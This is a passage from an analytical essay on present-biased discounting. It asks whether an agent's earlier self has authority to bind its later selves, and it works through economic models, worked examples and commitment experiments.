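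The locked-in preferences also still favour the start, and how much this matters depends on how long the start lasts and what the agent can do in it. In an exchange under PhilGoetz's post, the start lasts a generation. PhilGoetz had written that all discounting except the exponential kind is provably inconsistent. Steve_Rayhawk answered that this holds only for sliding discount curves, which an agent able to modify itself might give up. Carl Shulman replied that people are in fact inconsistent and would like to bind both their future selves and future generations. He wrote that they care more about themselves than about their successors, but hardly more about people 100 generations away than about people 101 generations away. If they could, he argued, they would commit to a policy that favoured their own generation but was "much more long-term focused thereafter".

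Hyperbolic weights applied to generations fit this description. If the generation g steps away gets the weight 1/(1 + g), the present generation counts itself twice as much as its children, while the weights of generations 100 and 101 differ by only 1 percent. The policy requires every later generation to be more patient than the first was.

A generation also has decades to use its advantage. If it counts all its successors at half weight, it will accept any gain for itself that causes them a total loss less than twice as large. When the stock is fixed and the benefits are logarithmic, this does limited harm. But the first generation may also be able to use up something its successors cannot replace, and perfect patience from then on will not restore it.

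Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, examines whether partiality between generations could justify discounting the interests of later ones, which he calls discounting for kinship. He defends the idea against objections by Parfit and finds several limitations, most of which he thinks disappear when a decision concerns the global community as a whole. If the idea is right, a generation that puts itself and its children first may be doing nothing wrong. However, each generation has different kin. The fifth generation has reasons of kinship to favour itself and the sixth, and these reasons support a discount curve that starts afresh with each generation. They give the fifth generation no reason of its own to keep the weights that suited the first.

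The claim that the bias takes effect only once also assumes that nothing the agent does later can benefit the binding self. One reason to doubt this comes from a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who observed that nobody can improve the experiences of people long dead, but one can still give them more of what they wanted, for instance by remembering and revering them. Suppose the binding self wanted a monument, and the agent counts the fulfilment of a wish as a benefit on the date when someone had the wish. The monument then gets the binding date's weight, no matter when the agent builds it. For the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per day, ten years after binding, that weight is 3,651 times the weight of the current day at that point. Its later selves might give up a great deal for the monument without being inconsistent. The problem does not arise if the agent counts only experiences, or rewards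 that arrive on a definite day.

An agent can also be neutral between dates and still be partial in other ways. If it counts its own benefits ten times as much as a stranger's, and discounts both by the same curve, it will still count them ten times as much after binding itself. This is true even of a beta-delta agent with δ = 1, which would then give equal weight to its own benefits next year and fifty years from now.

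The outcome is different if the agent discounts some people's benefits more steeply than others'. AlexMennen, commenting on PhilGoetz's post, reported caring about strangers equally at all dates, discounting the well-being of acquaintances, and discounting his own more steeply still. Suppose such an agent gives its own benefits t years away a weight of 10/(1 + t) and a stranger's benefits a weight of 1 at every date. If it never binds itself, it always counts its own present benefit ten times as much as a stranger's. If it freezes its current weights, it will count the two equally after nine years, and after nineteen it will count its own benefit half as much as a stranger's. The agent doesn't object to this when it binds itself, because it already gives its own benefits nineteen years away that lower weight.

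## Whether the binding self has authority over later selves

When the agent in the four-period example binds itself at period 0, its period-1 self, which had no say in the decision, gets 24 units instead of the 36 it would have taken. Whether the binding makes the agent better off depends on whose preferences count, and economists who work on present bias disagree about this.

### The first self, the long-run self and all the selves

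Many economists judge a plan by the preferences of the agent's first self. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, give the usual reason, which is that policy should help people reach the goals they had before their self-control failed. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi applied this standard to cigarette taxes in 2001. As Rasmusen (2012) describes their model, a smoker is a series of hyperbolic discounters who care somewhat about one another and pass on the effects of their smoking. Gruber and Kőszegi look for the tax that is best for the first self.

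Other economists judge by a "long-run self", the agent with β set to 1 and δ unchanged. In the four-period example δ is 1, so the long-run self, unlike the first self, would divide the stock equally. With δ = 0.9 it would choose 34.9, 31.4, 28.3 and 25.4, so it would not be temporally neutral even though it has no present bias.

The first-self and long-run standards are easy to confuse because they often recommend nearly the same plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a period before the first one, in which the person has nothing to decide. A self in that period plans as if β were 1, like the self in period −1 of the four-period example. Even if the first self does consume something, its plan differs little from the long-run plan when many periods follow, as in the 100-period example. But the first self actually makes a decision, whereas the long-run self may have preferences that the agent never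 holds. Caliendo and Findley therefore prefer the first self as the standard for commitment, which they take to mean keeping to one's own initial plan.

A third standard gives no self priority. Under this standard, one plan is better than another only if every self prefers it, judging by its own weights. Economists call a switch to the better plan a Pareto improvement, and usually apply the idea to groups of people.

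Critics of the first-self standard call it arbitrary. Isabelle Brocas, Juan Carrillo and Mathias Dewatripont wrote in 2004 that it has no normative foundation. Ariel Rubinstein asked why welfare should be judged by the first self's utility, though he was reporting an objection to behavioural economics that, according to Caliendo and Findley, he does not share. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) give the example of a cigarette tax that maximises the first self's utility. Smokers might vote against it on the day it takes effect, when the self it benefits is already "long dead".

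Gul and Pesendorfer also reject the all-selves standard, under which a planner needs the consent of every self. Suppose a smoker would welcome a tax if she could decide on it in advance, but would be worse off if it were introduced in a later period with immediate effect. The planner can't tell the two proposals apart and rejects both, including the one the smoker would have voted for. Gul and Pesendorfer want a standard by which a person is better off with whatever she chooses. That works only if the person who chooses in advance and the person who chooses later are the same agent with the same preferences, which is how they model her.

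### How the selves rank the binding

The table shows how much each self in the four-period example values three plans. As before, β is 1/2, δ is 1 and c units are worth ln c. Each self gives full weight to its own period, half weight to each later period and no weight to past periods.

| | Never bound (48, 36, 24, 12) | Bound at period 0 (48, 24, 24, 24) | Neutral (30, 30, 30, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
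| Self 0 | 8.494 | 8.638 | 8.503 |
| Self 1 | 6.415 | 6.356 | 6.802 |
| Self 2 | 4.421 | 4.767 | 5.102 |
| Self 3 | 2.485 | 3.178 | 3.401 |

Selves 0, 2 and 3 are better off if the agent binds itself at period 0 than if it never does. Self 1 is worse off, because the binding moves 12 units from period 1 to period 3, to which self 1 gives only half weight.

If a fifth period is added, self 1 also gains from the binding. Self 0 consumes 40 of the 120 units and leaves 80. If the agent never binds itself, the later selves consume 32, 24, 16 and 8, which self 1 values at 7.481. If self 0 binds the agent, they consume 20 each, which self 1 values at 7.489. Self 1 still consumes 12 fewer units in its own period, but the binding restrains more selves after it, and self 1 wants them restrained as much as self 0 does.

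Caliendo and Findley show that this happens generally in two kinds of problem. In one, a tree bears a piece of fruit each period, and a self can eat its fruit unripe or leave it to ripen for one more period. If unripe fruit is worth 1/2, ripe fruit is worth 1 and β is below 1/2, every self eats its fruit unripe, although each would like the others to wait.

Suppose there are T periods, including self 1's, and the last fruit appears in the period before the end. If self 1 could commit the later selves to waiting, it would go hungry in its own period and have ripe fruit in each of the T − 1 periods after that, which it values at β(T − 1). Without commitment, it gets 1/2 at once and 1/2 in each of the next T − 2 periods, which it values at 1/2 + β(T − 2)/2. Self 1 therefore gains from commitment whenever β is above 1/T, which takes three periods if β = 0.4 and eleven if β = 0.1. The later selves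 gain whenever self 1 does, so the gain is unanimous exactly when self 1 gains. If the tree lives for ever, all selves gain whatever the value of β.

In this example, self 1's sacrifice stays the same size as T grows, while each additional period adds another piece of fruit that would otherwise be eaten too early. Caliendo and Findley explain that when an agent has few selves, each has enough influence to get something close to what it wants, but when there are many, no self gets what it wants, so there are more plans that all of them prefer.

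Their second problem is a cake of fixed size with logarithmic benefits, like the stock of 120 units. They calculated the number of periods needed for a range of values of β. With β = 1/2, four periods are needed after the first self's period, which matches the five-period case above. For a cake that lasts a week, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95, the first self would leave 12.2 percent of it for day seven, compared with 8.1 percent if no one is bound. The day-one self would give up 0.85 percent of the cake to have the first self's plan, and the day-seven self would give up about a third.

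The figure for day seven assumes that selves do not care about past consumption. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) set out the all-selves test that Caliendo and Findley use, and complained that earlier applications simply assumed this indifference. In the five-period case, a self 2 that counted the past in full would object to the binding, because it would gain 0.387 from its own period onwards but lose 0.470 from self 1 having consumed 20 units instead of 32. For β = 1/2, Caliendo and Findley find that if selves count the past in full, they need eight periods instead of four before they all agree. They also find unanimous gains in a model of saving over a lifetime, whatever weight the selves give to the past.

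The result also depends on the agent being sophisticated. A naive self expects one future and gets another, and Caliendo and Findley say they do not know how to define its welfare. The selves must also care about each other's consumption, since a self that cared only about its own period could only lose by giving something up. In both problems, the result also depends on the first self having nothing to eat in its own period. This puts it in the same position as O'Donoghue and Rabin's imaginary self, and with δ = 1 it divides the cake equally. Its choice is therefore a poor test of whether a self that can favour itself should have authority over the others.

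### Unanimous gains do not make the plan impartial

In the five-period case, the first self favours itself, and every self still gains. But those gains are measured only against never binding, and other plans can also make every self better off by that measure.

The neutral plan meets the all-selves standard even with four periods, where binding at period 0 does not. As the table shows, self 0 slightly prefers 30 units in each period to never binding (8.503 against 8.494), even though it gives up 18 units of its own. The later selves prefer the neutral plan by more. So the neutral plan needs fewer periods than the first self's plan to meet the standard.

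With six periods, binding at period 1 passes as well. Suppose the agent has 420 units.

| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bound | 120 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Bound at period 0 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Bound at period 1 | 120 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Temporal neutrality | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If they ignore the past, all six selves prefer each of the other three plans to never binding. Self 0 likes its own binding plan best. Self 1 prefers its own binding plan to self 0's (12.43 against 12.28), and every self except self 0 prefers the neutral plan to self 0's.

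An impartial judge would choose the last row. The later selves accept self 0's plan only because the alternative on offer is worse for them, and for the same reason they would accept a good deal of unfairness. Self 0 gets to choose the plan because it moves first. Caliendo and Findley themselves suggest testing how arbitrary that plan is by checking how many other plans beat the unbound outcome for every self.

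### Taking sides

Philosophers and economists outside this literature have mostly discussed cases in which two selves want quite different things. Schelling begins his lecture on self-command with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump with a hot iron. He begs them not to, clearly and knowing what is at stake, but later shows no sign of resentment.

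Schelling first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's position he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he wondered what his thanks would prove, since the man giving them would no longer be facing the iron. If he learned that his other leg was infected and needed the same treatment, he might want to take back his thanks for fear that the sailors would think he wanted it done again.

Schelling concludes that he can't determine whether an hour of extreme pain is worth the life it saves, any more than he could if the pain and the life belonged to different people. He takes sides instead, though he doesn't think he is well placed to do so fairly. He notes that he writes about getting up in the morning only when he is awake, so the self that might prefer to stay in bed goes unrepresented. The same could be said of an economist who recommends a savings plan for other people's later years.

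In a footnote, Schelling reports Jon Elster's test for finding a person's authentic self. Typically one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which thinks only about the current episode, and Elster proposed siding with the planner. The test gives a clear answer for Ulysses but does not distinguish between the selves of a present-biased agent. In the six-period example, self 1 would bind the selves after it if it could, just as self 0 would bind self 1, and each plans sensibly for every period except its own.

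Elster came to doubt his comparison of Ulysses to countries that adopt constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he accepted that people who write a constitution are often trying to bind others, not themselves. If an agent's selves are as separate as the models make them, an individual who binds their later selves is also binding others. Self 0, the self that does the binding, consumes the same amount whether or not it binds the agent, so all the restraint falls on later selves.

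Parfit describes a case in which an earlier self seems to have a better claim. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she could plausibly regard her promise as made to the young man, so that the older man cannot release her from it.

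The young man's claim rests on his ideals. Someone who admires them may want his wife to keep the promise for that reason alone, whichever self asked for it, while someone who thinks them foolish might not want her to keep it. Self 0 has no comparable ideal to protect. Self 1 has not been corrupted. It has the same discount curve as self 0 and differs only in its date. If self 0 asked a friend to ignore self 1 because self 1 would favour its own period, the friend could reply that self 0 was also favouring its own.

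The friend might still help. Schelling allows that both selves may be authentic, in which case the problem is to deal fairly with two parties who have opposite needs. Self 0's request and self 1's then both count, and neither takes priority because it came first or last. One way to decide between them would be to add up the selves' preferences.

### If present bias is a temptation

Schelling thinks that in ordinary planning, a person behaves as if a timeless manager were treating her momentary selves evenhandedly, and that this manager is missing when people struggle with themselves. Gul and Pesendorfer think instead that there is a single agent with unchanging preferences, and that what looks like a change of mind is the effect of temptation.

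In their model the agent has preferences about which options will be available to it, as well as about what it gets. It values a set of options at

max(u + v) − max v,

where u is how good an option is if the agent is committed to it, v is how tempting it is, and each maximum is over the options in the set. The agent chooses the option with the highest u + v.

Suppose the agent chooses between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. Let u be the size of a reward and v its temptation value on Tuesday. The 16 has a v of 8 because the agent could have it immediately, and the 30 has a v of 0. Then u + v is 24 for the smaller reward and 30 for the larger, so the agent waits. But it values having both options at 30 − 8 = 22, whereas it would value having only the larger reward at 30. The difference of 8 is the loss from resisting temptation. If the smaller reward's temptation value were 16 instead,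 the agent would take that reward and value having both options at 16.

A tempted agent would rather not have the option, whether it resists or gives in, and it still has this preference while it is giving in. Gul and Pesendorfer describe someone who arranges never to smoke and then starts again when a stranger unexpectedly offers a pack. They see no inconsistency, because the smoker can still wish the cigarettes were not there.

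On this account, the argument about frozen weights rests on a false description of the agent. No later self loses out when the agent binds itself on Monday, and the binding does not make a biased set of weights permanent. Afterwards the agent acts on u, which in the example treats Tuesday and Wednesday alike. If u did discount Wednesday, that discounting would exist apart from the temptation. The timing of the binding still matters. An agent that chooses a binding while an immediate reward is within reach chooses by u + v, so it may secure the reward first and rule out temptation only for later.

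It is uncertain whether the single-self account can settle the question of authority, because the same behaviour often fits an account with multiple selves. Gul and Pesendorfer show that if there are finitely many options and no chance events, their model can reproduce everything a sophisticated beta-delta agent does, provided the temptations are strong enough. Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, rewrite the model as a costly conflict between a "planner" and a "doer" inside one person, which reintroduces two parties but predicts the same choices.

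In the temptation model, self-control is costly, so an agent has reason to remove even an option that it expects to refuse. A beta-delta agent has no such reason. Séverine Toussaert tested this difference in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* (2018). Her subjects had a tedious task to do, with the chance to read a story instead of concentrating. Before they began, she asked them to rank having the story available, not having it available, and having to read it. Between a quarter and a third wanted the story to be unavailable even though they expected to resist it, and almost all of those who then had access to it anyway did resist. So the temptation model describes some people better than the beta-delta model does, but it doesn't account for most of her subjects.

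### If present bias comes from not knowing

One danger Schelling sees in enforceable vows is that people may learn something relevant after making them. A man arranges to pay a penalty whenever someone sees him smoking, then finds out that he has a terminal illness or that harmless tobacco has come on the market. A binding strong enough to defeat temptation may also prevent him from acting on the news. This is a greater problem if the discounting was itself a response to ignorance.

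Peter Sozou described how that could happen in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998). Imagine an agent that is neutral between dates but knows that some accident may wipe out a reward before it arrives. If the accident has a constant rate of λ per day, the reward survives for t days with probability e^(−λt), and the agent should discount it exponentially. Now suppose the agent does not know λ. If it thinks that λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, its probability that the reward survives is the average of e^(−λt) over that distribution, which is

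1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic curve, and with k = 1 the agent plans on Monday exactly like the agent in the Monday example.

But it should not change its mind on Tuesday. If the rewards have survived until then, this is some evidence that the danger is small. The probability that the 30 survives another day is now 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, so the agent values it at 20 and waits. It would take the 16 only if it forgot this evidence and went back to Monday's estimate of the danger, a mistake that Monday's binding would correct.

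The correction works only if the agent learns nothing new except that it has survived. Suppose it learns on Tuesday that no accident can happen. Offered 21 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, it should wait, but if it has frozen its Monday weights, it takes the 21. It has treated Monday's estimate of the danger as a preference, and it will keep acting on that outdated estimate for as long as the weights stay frozen. An agent that understood where its weights came from would fix its neutrality between dates, if it fixed anything, and let the probabilities change with new evidence.

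In *Myopia and Discounting* (2017), Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson derive the same curve from poor foresight. Their agent is perfectly patient, but it has to estimate what a future event will be worth by imagining it, and its picture gets less accurate with distance. Suppose the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay t, and the agent starts from the assumption that events are worth zero on average. It then does best to shrink each estimate towards zero by the factor

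D(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where k is the variance of the error at a delay of one period, divided by the variance of the events' true values.

With k = 1, the agent's average estimates of two events really worth 16 and 30 match the values in the Monday example, so it will tend to make the same switch from waiting on Monday to not waiting on Tuesday. Monday's choice is better in this case, but the agent doesn't know the true values, and it does better on average by deciding on Tuesday, when it has more information. Gabaix and Laibson conclude that such agents reverse their preferences but don't want to commit themselves, because they lack foresight, not self-control.

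Freezing the weights would be a bad idea for this agent, because it would keep discounting an event as distant and vague even after the event had become close and clear. The latest self has the best claim to authority here, contrary to the first-self standard.

The binding self may also lack the settled preferences it has in these models. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, doubts that people have "true preferences". He thinks they probably combine the many aspects of their experience into an overall judgment only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. If so, a person who chooses on Monday for Tuesday forms one judgment on Monday and would have formed another on Tuesday, so Tuesday's impulse would not be distorting a settled view.

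### What people do when they can bind themselves

The case for siding with the early self is stronger if its choices are stable and it knows what it is restraining. Experiments that offer people a way to bind themselves give some evidence on both conditions.

Outside experiments, people do not seem to bind themselves very often. The teaching slides *Temptation and Self Control* list New Year's resolutions and gym memberships as informal examples, and say that behavioural economists created most of the formal devices, which remain fairly small. The website stickK, where users set themselves penalties, had recorded 424,000 commitments. Institutions bind people far more often, as when a university requires doctoral students to meet a series of deadlines. They do not usually advertise this as a service, and explaining why was one aim of Laibson (2018), *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle,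 and Model-Free Equilibrium*.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer a savings account to 710 randomly chosen clients. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, but clients could not withdraw anything until they reached a date or a total they had set themselves. Of those offered the account, 28 percent opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to sign up, as one would expect if they knew about their bias and wanted to restrain it. The experiment doesn't show whether clients were later glad of the restriction, since higher savings are what the early self wanted.

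Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger studied two grocery delivery programmes in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020). Customers chose food in advance and could change their order when it arrived, and many did. When the researchers let customers commit to their advance orders, about half accepted, disproportionately those who had changed their orders little or not at all. The customers with the largest conflict between their earlier and later selves were the least likely to bind themselves, perhaps because they were unaware of the conflict.

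The strongest reason to distrust early choices comes from a study of gym members. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 members contracts that would pay them only if they came often enough. Members could have taken the same money unconditionally, so the contract made sense only as a way to put pressure on themselves. Many took it and went on to exercise more. But the researchers also offered contracts that paid only if a member came fewer than a certain number of times, and about half of the people who chose a contract for more visits also chose one of these.

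People who would sign both a contract to exercise more and a contract to exercise less can hardly have had a settled wish to do both. Carrera and colleagues attribute much of the demand for these contracts to noise in how people valued them, and to people's mistaken beliefs about their own inconsistency. Demand fell when the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of their inconsistency. If an earlier self would sign either contract, its choice gives later selves little reason to comply.

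## Ways to become consistent without one moment deciding

In the argument's first step, the agent's self at one moment chooses the binding act for all its other selves. But these selves might instead plan around one another, keep to a shared rule, settle on a constant discount rate, or act on the sum of their preferences. An outside firm can also make an agent's behaviour more consistent without the agent understanding how.

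### Planning around later selves

Strotz's consistent planning has since become a branch of game theory in which the players are the agent's selves at different dates. In *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016) let each self control only what the agent does on its own date. A plan is an equilibrium if each self does best by following it, given that all later selves will follow it too. In continuous time, a choice that lasts only a single moment has no effect, so Björk and colleagues let a self depart from the plan for a short stretch and require that the limit of its gain per unit of time, as the stretch shrinks to zero, not be positive.

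In the four-period example, the sophisticated agent consumes 48, 36, 24 and 12 units in equilibrium. No self departs from this plan, so the agent behaves consistently, although its selves still disagree about how to divide the stock.

Someone who saw only the consumption could mistake this agent for a bound one, because an agent with the frozen weights 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 would consume the same amounts. None of the four selves has these weights. Björk and colleagues prove more generally that every time-inconsistent problem has a consistent counterpart that leads to the same behaviour. In Mbodji and Pirvu's model, the investor's equilibrium plan is the one that an investor with a different discount rate would commit to. This other rate varies over time and always lies between the lowest and highest rates on the original curve.

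Barro found a case in which the substitute rate is constant. If a household has logarithmic benefits, an unlimited future and no means of commitment, it behaves as if it discounted exponentially at the rate

λ = 1 / (area under its discount curve).

For an exponential curve with rate ρ, the area is 1/ρ, so λ equals ρ. Under beta-delta discounting with a very short present, the area is about β/ρ, so λ is about ρ/β. With ρ at 2 percent a year and β between 1/2 and 2/3, the household acts as if it discounted at 3 to 4 percent. In Barro's earlier illustration, the household's rate would fall from 52 percent towards 2 percent if it bound itself. Without a binding, it acts as if it discounted at a steady 5.2 percent. The formula does not apply to the plain hyperbolic curve, because the area under that curve is infinite.

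The substitute weights can change from one problem to the next, and finding them requires already knowing the equilibrium. In the four-period example, the unbound agent consumes as if period 1 had three quarters of the weight of period 0. If a fifth period is added, the agent consumes 40 units and then 32, as if period 1 had four fifths of the weight. *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors* (2009) finds that, in a model with an end date and logarithmic or power benefits, the agent invests like one with a constant discount rate but does not consume like one.

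The agent also stops resembling an exponential discounter when it is offered a way to commit, which an exponential discounter has no use for. In one of Barro's simulations, households that unexpectedly gain the power to commit raise their consumption by 76 percent at once. Their consumption falls below its former path after 1.9 years and rises above it permanently only after 41 years. Before they could commit, the households discounted at an average of their short-run and long-run rates. Commitment lets the current self apply the short-run rate to itself and the long-run rate to later selves. The initial effect can also go the other way. In Mbodji and Pirvu's numerical example, the investor who cannot commit consumes more at first than the one who can.

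Equilibrium planning therefore produces consistent behaviour without any one self deciding for the rest. If the argument is that freezing is the only way to become consistent, it leaves out this alternative. But equilibrium planning divides the stock less evenly across periods than binding does. Each self favours its own period and earlier selves draw on the stock first, so in the four-period example the last period gets a quarter as much as the first.

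Equilibrium plans have an advantage when circumstances change. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, argue that an agent that learns while acting on a person's behalf should keep its plan open to review, because a plan fixed at the start may be based on conditions that never arise. Their learning method works backwards from the last period. Progress on learning equilibria for agents that act in continuous time is still very limited, according to *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026).

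### Rules that one lapse would break

A self that cannot control later selves may still influence them by setting a precedent. Dong (2025), in *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, credits the psychologist George Ainslie with using rigid personal rules to explain why addicts tend either to consume little or to relapse completely. Someone who keeps such a rule treats one drink as a sign that many more will follow, and once she has broken the rule she may give up trying to control herself.

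Caliendo and Findley's fruit tree example shows how this can work. Suppose the tree lives forever, unripe fruit is worth 1/2, ripe fruit is worth 1, β is 0.4 and δ is 0.9. A self that thinks only about today's fruit eats it unripe, because it values the ripe fruit at only 0.36.

Suppose each self follows the rule of waiting for the fruit to ripen unless an earlier self has eaten it unripe, in which case it eats unripe fruit too. A self that waits gets ripe fruit in every later period, which is worth 3.6 to it. A self that lapses gets 1/2 now and 1/2 in every later period, which is worth only 2.3, so each self waits. It does so only because it expects that a lapse would lead to others. If later selves ignored the lapse, lapsing would be worth 3.74, and the self would eat the fruit unripe.

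Other rules also work, such as waiting on alternate days and eating unripe fruit on the days between. A self whose turn it is to wait values keeping this rule at 2.84, which is still more than 2.3. The discount weights are the same under both rules, so they do not determine which one the agent will follow.

These rules fail if the tree has a known last period. The last self that could wait has no later cooperation to lose, so it eats, and then the self before it has nothing to lose either. Barro mentions that equilibria based on punishment unravel in this way, and he leaves them out of his analysis. Forgiveness is also a problem. After a lapse, all later selves would do better to restart the rule, but a self that expects them to do so has no reason not to lapse.

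In Dong's model, addiction makes the relapse believable. The consumer has a stock s of past consumption, which changes according to

s(t+1) = ρs(t) + a(t),

where a(t) is what she consumes in period t and ρ, here a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the stock that remains. A larger stock lowers her well-being but makes further consumption more attractive. She has beta-delta preferences, and her choice in each period depends only on the stock.

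A bright line is a level of the stock at which her behaviour changes sharply. As long as the stock is at or below the line, later selves keep it there. If it rises even slightly above, they let it climb to a much higher level and stay there. So by holding back, a self at the line can ensure that all later selves do too.

A line that permits some consumption is fragile. Where behaviour jumps at the line, a self on it must be exactly indifferent between staying and bingeing. If it preferred to binge, it would cross. If it preferred to stay, a self that found the stock slightly too high would bring it back down, so crossing the line would have no lasting consequences. Because the self on the line is indifferent, an unexpected craving is enough to make the consumer cross. A line at complete abstinence is more robust because no later self can undo a first lapse, so the self on the line can strictly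 prefer to stay. Dong suggests this may be why over 90 percent of addiction treatment programmes in the United States are based on abstinence.

Dong proves that without a bright line, a consumer who is patient enough in the long run ends up consuming at least as much as a time-consistent consumer with the discount factor

βδ/(1 − δ + βδ).

For β = 1/2 and δ = 0.98, this is about 0.96, so her present bias effectively doubles her long-run discount rate from 2 to 4 percent, as in Barro's formula. A consumer who starts below a bright line avoids this outcome.

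If past consumption also makes current consumption sufficiently more attractive, every equilibrium without a bright line has a counterpart with one that is at least as good for every self and better for some. This holds for starting stocks near or above the line, and for all starting stocks if the line is at abstinence. A self near the line could always ignore it and get what it would have got without the rule, so the option to cooperate can't make it worse off.

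Each self decides whether to keep the rule, and none changes its preferences. The rule depends on the selves staying present-biased. Dong finds that a time-consistent consumer will generally not have a bright line, and neither will a fully naive one, at least with quadratic benefits. An agent that rewrote its weights to become consistent would remove the threat of relapse that had made it keep its rule.

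The rule need not be impartial either. When the long-run discount factor δ is high enough, a range of lines is stable. The most lenient is the level that a time-consistent consumer with the same δ would settle at. Dong follows Ainslie in calling the result of an overly strict rule compulsion, and gives anorexia as an example. If the earliest self suggests the line, it has some of the power of a binding self, but it can only choose among lines that later selves will keep.

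### Accepting a constant rate

According to abramdemski's post, the present self may settle for a constant rate, always discounting as steeply as it does now, because it is hard to make later selves accept a flat curve. The post suggests that any discount factor could be a stable end point. Someone who learns to make and keep very long-term plans could end up with a factor close to 1, and someone who believes that only the present moment matters could end up with 0. Which one a person reaches depends on something other than the wish to be consistent.

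The theorem on sliding curves supports this, since every exponential discount curve is consistent. Once an agent discounts exponentially, it has no conflict left to resolve. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that bound, naive and sophisticated agents then have the same optimal policies. Only a discount factor of 1 gives temporal neutrality, and consistency is no reason to prefer it to other factors.

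It is less clear why a present-biased self would choose a constant rate, since by its own weights no plan is better than the one it gets by freezing them. In the four-period example, the constant factor that suits the period-0 self best is about 0.78, which gives roughly 42, 33, 26 and 20 units. The self would value this as much as its own plan with 1.8 percent less stock, so it will freeze its weights instead if it can do so without giving anything up.

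But it may not be able to. Measured in the same way, the period-0 self loses 5.6 percent of the stock by never binding. It would therefore rather adopt any factor from about 0.61 to 1, including 0.78, than go on as it is. Even under full neutrality it loses slightly less, 5.3 percent. A constant rate may also be easier to adopt than a frozen curve, because the agent does not have to remember when it bound itself. Strotz's account of parents teaching children to plan at a constant rate fits this better than it fits a deliberate choice by one self.

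*Overcompensating for Present Bias* (2025) tries to measure how much an agent loses by correcting its own bias. An agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 divides a fixed endowment over three periods. If it replaces its weights with 1, δ and δ², it consumes 37, 33 and 30 percent of the endowment instead of 49, 31 and 20 percent. Judged by its original weights, this change is as bad as losing about 4 percent of the endowment. The preprint concludes that agents may do better to accept their bias.

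However, the original weights in this model are 1, βδ and β²δ², which form an exponential curve with the factor 0.63, so the agent is impatient but already consistent. With true beta-delta weights of 1, βδ and βδ², the same correction would cause a loss of about 1.5 percent. Either case must involve some loss, since any agent does worse by its own weights if it acts on different ones. The calculation doesn't show that the original weights deserve priority over the weights of later selves.

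If the present self chooses a constant discount rate, one time slice is still deciding, but with fewer options. No slice decides if upbringing instils the rate, and the agent's attitude to the future then depends on what its parents and neighbours thought was prudent.

### Adding up what the selves want

An arbiter could instead give every self an equal say by adding up the values they put on each plan. If the selves in the four-period example don't care about the past, period 0 gets a total weight of 1, all from self 0. Period 1 gets 1/2 from self 0 and 1 from self 1, for a total of 1.5. The totals for periods 2 and 3 are 2 and 2.5.

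Dividing the 120 units in proportion to these totals gives about 17, 26, 34 and 43. The arbiter has treated the selves alike, but the last period gets two and a half times as much as the first because every self cares about the last period and only one cares about the first.

The result changes if the selves also value the past, or if the arbiter puts their preferences on a different scale.

| What the arbiter adds up | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
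|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present and later periods only | 17.1 | 25.7 | 34.3 | 42.9 |
| The same, with each self's weights scaled to add up to 1 | 12 | 21 | 33.5 | 53.5 |
| Past periods included at weight 1/2 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Past periods included at weight 1 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 27.7 | 23.1 |

If each self gives past and future periods the same weight of 1/2, every period gets a weight of 1 from its own self and 1/2 from each of the other three, for a total of 2.5, so the division is neutral. This result depends on the beta-delta curve giving all periods other than the present the same weight. If the selves used the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 in both directions, the two middle periods would get 31.7 units each and the outer two 28.3, because the middle periods are closer on average to the four selves.

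Impartiality between selves differs from temporal neutrality. Someone who wants to be fair to the selves has to decide whether to count each self's wishes about the past, and to choose a scale for each self's weights. The first decision matters most to the selves whose periods come early. On the second, rescaling a self's weights does not change its choices, so the agent's behaviour cannot reveal how much its selves' preferences should count against one another.

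The arbiter must also keep counting selves whose periods are over. If it drops self 0 from the sum after period 0, the totals for the last three periods change from 1.5, 2 and 2.5 to 1, 1.5 and 2. The new totals are not proportional to the old ones, so the arbiter would become inconsistent. If it keeps the full sum, the weights stay fixed to calendar dates, as frozen weights do, but they come from all the selves.

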